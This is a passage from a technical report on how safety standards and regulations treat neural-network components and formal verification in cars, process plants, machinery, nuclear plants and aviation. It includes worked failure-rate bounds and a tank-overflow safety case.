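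A network can also cause a crash without malfunctioning. If glare hides a stopped truck and every component works as designed, the fault lies in the design. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers these cases. Under this standard, manufacturers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, and sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They then try to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown.

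Once the manufacturer has identified a scenario, a proof can show that the car handles every variation of it within stated limits. But a verifier searches only the region it is given, so it cannot find scenarios the manufacturer has missed, such as floodwater or a reflective wall. Road testing and reports from vehicles in use are better at finding these.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI in vehicles. It requires a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that the AI component meets its safety requirements. It also covers how to choose data and monitor the component in use. A proof can be part of the evidence, but compliance does not require one.

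The United Nations' vehicle rules contain at least one condition that an engineer could give to a verifier almost as written. UN Regulation No. 157 governs automated lane keeping on motorways. In its original version of 2020, the car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead of it if the time to collision is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula allows for a delay of 0.35 seconds, followed by braking at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 12 m/s, the limit is 1.35 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 16.2 m. The duty applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

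A closed-loop proof could cover every closing speed and gap that meet this condition, while track tests can only sample them. But the proof would have to assume that the car detects the other vehicle within the 0.72 seconds, which depends on its sensors and the weather. The regulation relies on tests and an audit of the manufacturer's processes, and does not require a formal proof.

The UN's broader rules for automated driving systems, which its vehicle forum prepared for adoption in 2026, depend more on the manufacturer's argument. The manufacturer presents a safety case, and the authority audits how the company manages safety and checks the claims with tests on tracks and roads. The manufacturer must then monitor vehicles in service and report safety problems. These rules also leave formal proof optional. A proof about cut-ins could support one part of the safety case, and in-service monitoring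 could show whether its assumptions hold. If monitoring shows that cars take 0.9 seconds to detect a vehicle cutting in, and the proof assumed a shorter time, the proof no longer supports the claim.

### Plants and machinery

IEC 61508 is the general functional-safety standard for industrial systems, and other standards adapt it to particular industries. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a limit on how often a safety function may fail. For example, a shut-off system that is rarely needed must fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands to meet SIL 3.

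The 2010 edition "highly recommends" formal proof for verifying software at SIL 4, which is stronger support than any other rule discussed here gives. Again, the committee had conventional programs in mind. The same edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

ISO and IEC's technical report TR 5469 (2024) classifies AI technologies used in safety functions by whether existing safety standards can apply to them in full, only with additional methods, or not at all. A small network whose required behaviour an engineer can write down and verify is more likely to meet those standards than one that interprets camera images. The report is guidance, but ISO and IEC are turning it into a specification with requirements.

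In process plants such as refineries, IEC 61511 generally separates the system that controls the process from the one that shuts it down. A firm can therefore use a learned controller for ordinary operation and a conventional shut-off for emergencies. If the control system does not follow the standard, the firm may not assume that its dangerous failures occur less often than once every 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour). A proof about the network cannot remove this limit, because the control system also contains hardware and other software that can fail.

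The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers learned behaviour in more detail. A control system with "self-evolving behaviour" must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. If a robot arm's movement space is a box with known dimensions, the manufacturer can write this requirement as a closed-loop property and try to prove it. The regulation does not require a proof, but an independent body must assess safety components whose self-evolving behaviour relies on machine learning. The wording leaves room for dispute over whether this includes a network whose weights no longer change after sale.

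The AI Act would have added its own high-risk duties to those in the EU's machinery rules. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026), the 2026 amendments remove this overlap by covering AI in machinery under the machinery rules, but medical devices and toys remain subject to both the AI Act and their own product rules.

Nuclear regulators in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper on AI in 2024. It gives principles instead of requirements, and emphasises established safety engineering, system design that limits the consequences of AI errors, and a documented safety case. It does not make formal proof a condition for using AI. A plant operator could include a proof in the safety case, but would also have to show what happens if the AI component fails.

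### What a target of one in a billion requires

For large aeroplanes, certification guidance limits the average probability of a catastrophic failure to about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. At that rate, a fleet that flies a million hours a year would have one such failure about every thousand years. The limit applies to the whole system over time, including its sensors, computers and actuators. A robustness proof covers only the network, and only within the verified region. It does not show how many hours the aircraft spends in that region.

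To connect the two, suppose a closed-loop proof shows that the controller cannot cause a catastrophe as long as the aircraft stays in the verified region and the proof's other assumptions hold. Let q be the chance per hour that the aircraft leaves the region or an assumption fails. Let c be the chance that this leads to a catastrophe, and let r be the hourly rate of catastrophes from all other causes. The total rate is then at most

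q × c + r.

If q is 10⁻⁴ per hour and nothing is known about what happens outside the region, c could be 1. Even if r is zero, the proof alone supports a bound no lower than 10⁻⁴ per hour, 100,000 times the target. A faster verifier or a certificate with exact fractions would not improve this bound, because all the risk in this case comes from outside the region.

The developer can reduce q by proving safety over a larger region, or reduce c with a fallback. If q stays at 10⁻⁴, the fallback may fail at most once in 100,000 exits, and that failure rate would use up the whole allowance of 10⁻⁹.

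Separating the two factors makes testing more practical. Showing by direct testing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. Showing that q is below 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 hours without an exit, and showing that c is below 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 successful trials of the fallback. The trials are still expensive, but the developer could run most of them in simulation if it can show that the simulator is accurate enough.

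These trials must resemble real exits. Suppose 1% of exits happen because ice blocks a speed sensor, and the fallback uses the same sensor and always fails in these cases. Then c is at least 0.01 and the catastrophe rate can reach 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the target. If the developer tested the fallback only with working sensors, all 300,000 trials could succeed without revealing this failure.

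With only an open-loop proof, the formula would need another term for failures inside the region.

Aviation authorities do not normally accept a failure probability for software errors. They ask for more rigorous development, graded by assurance level, as the consequences of an error increase. Calculating a failure probability therefore cannot replace the assurance levels, but a developer can use it to decide whether to work next on better proofs or a better fallback.

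### A worked claim: "the tank never overflows"

The water tank from the verification experiments is small enough to serve as a complete example. The level starts near 2 m, the inflow adds between 0.1 and 0.3 m each minute, and a network opens a drain that lowers the level by ReLU(0.5h − 0.8), where h is the level in metres. The earlier proof assumed a perfect sensor and showed that the level stays between 1.8 and 2.2 m. The operator wants to claim that the level never exceeds 3 m, even if a pipe bursts or the drain sticks.

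First, suppose the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.05 m. If the reading is too low, the network opens the drain too little, by up to 0.025 m. From a level of 2.25 m, the next level is at most

0.5 × 2.25 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.025 = 2.25 m.

The same calculation at 1.75 m gives a minimum of 1.75 m. Once the level is between 1.75 and 2.25 m, it therefore stays there, and this slightly wider range replaces the old one.

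The monitor uses a second sensor of a different type, which can also be wrong by up to 0.05 m. It checks the level every 10 seconds and closes the inlet valve if the reading exceeds 2.30 m. In normal operation the reading never exceeds that value, so the monitor raises no false alarms. But the true level can reach 2.35 m without triggering it.

The valve takes 30 seconds to close, so water may flow in for up to 40 seconds after the level passes 2.35 m. If a burst pipe raises the inflow to 0.8 m per minute and the drain is stuck shut, the level rises another 0.53 m and stops at about 2.88 m. The fallback prevents an overflow for any inflow up to 0.975 m per minute.

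| Part of the claim | What the developer would record |
|---|---|
| Verified region of the network | Levels from 1.75 to 2.25 m and inflows from 0.1 to 0.3 m per minute |
| Region that the fallback covers | Inflows up to 0.975 m per minute, even with the drain shut |
| Plant model | The tank has straight sides; inflow and drainage are steady within each minute; the drain follows the network's command in the verified region |
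| Sensing assumptions | Each sensor is accurate to 0.05 m; the two sensors do not fail together |
| Evidence | A proof for the deployed network; flow records from the plant; calibration records for both sensors; timed tests of the valve |
| Gaps | Larger inflows, a valve that fails to close, a power cut that disables both systems, and the effect of a closed inlet on equipment upstream |

The last gap could be the most serious. If the water comes from a cooling circuit, closing the inlet may protect the tank but overheat a reactor. The proof would still be correct, because its plant model ends at the inlet valve.

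The operator can also estimate how often the tank would overflow. Suppose burst pipes and stuck drains push the level out of the verified region once in 10,000 hours, and control system faults do so once in 100,000 hours. The second figure is the lowest rate that IEC 61511 allows the operator to assume for a control system that doesn't follow the standard. The fallback would then be needed 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. If it fails 1 in 1,000 of those times, the tank overflows 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, or about once in a thousand years.

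This estimate leaves out inflows too large for the fallback. If 1 in 1,000 burst pipes and stuck drains involves such an inflow, the overflow rate almost doubles. The operator would learn more from studying large bursts than from a more precise analysis of the neural network.

The proof still matters because it reduces the number of emergencies. If an unverified network let the level drift too high once in 1,000 hours, the fallback would be needed, and the tank would overflow, about ten times as often.

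### Who should approve the verified region

The developer should propose the region because it knows the machine and has most of the data. It should not also approve the region, because it can often make a poor network pass by leaving out the conditions in which the network fails. For example, the tank's developer could classify every inflow above 0.2 m per minute as abnormal, although such inflows occur at the plant every day.

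Before the developer runs the verifier, an independent assessor should approve the parts that evidence can settle, such as the range of normal inflows, the accuracy of the sensors and how often the plant leaves the region. The assessor should then check the proof. IEC 61508 already calls for more independent assessors when failures would have worse consequences.

The authority should approve the exclusions when a failure could kill people, because accepting the risk of an inflow above 0.975 m per minute is a public safety decision as well as a technical one. EASA encourages authorities to consider which evidence they can review directly and which may need independent assessment. An authority can judge a list of excluded conditions without seeing the network. Checking the proof is harder from outside, since solver-based verification requires full access to the model's architecture and weights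 (*Bounding the Black Box*, 2026). An independent assessor would need that access under a confidentiality agreement.

This division also makes retraining easier. If a retrained network passes verification over the whole approved region, the assessor can check the new proof and the authority does not have to reconsider the exclusions. If it passes only over a smaller region, the developer has to either keep using the old network or ask the authority to accept the additional risk.
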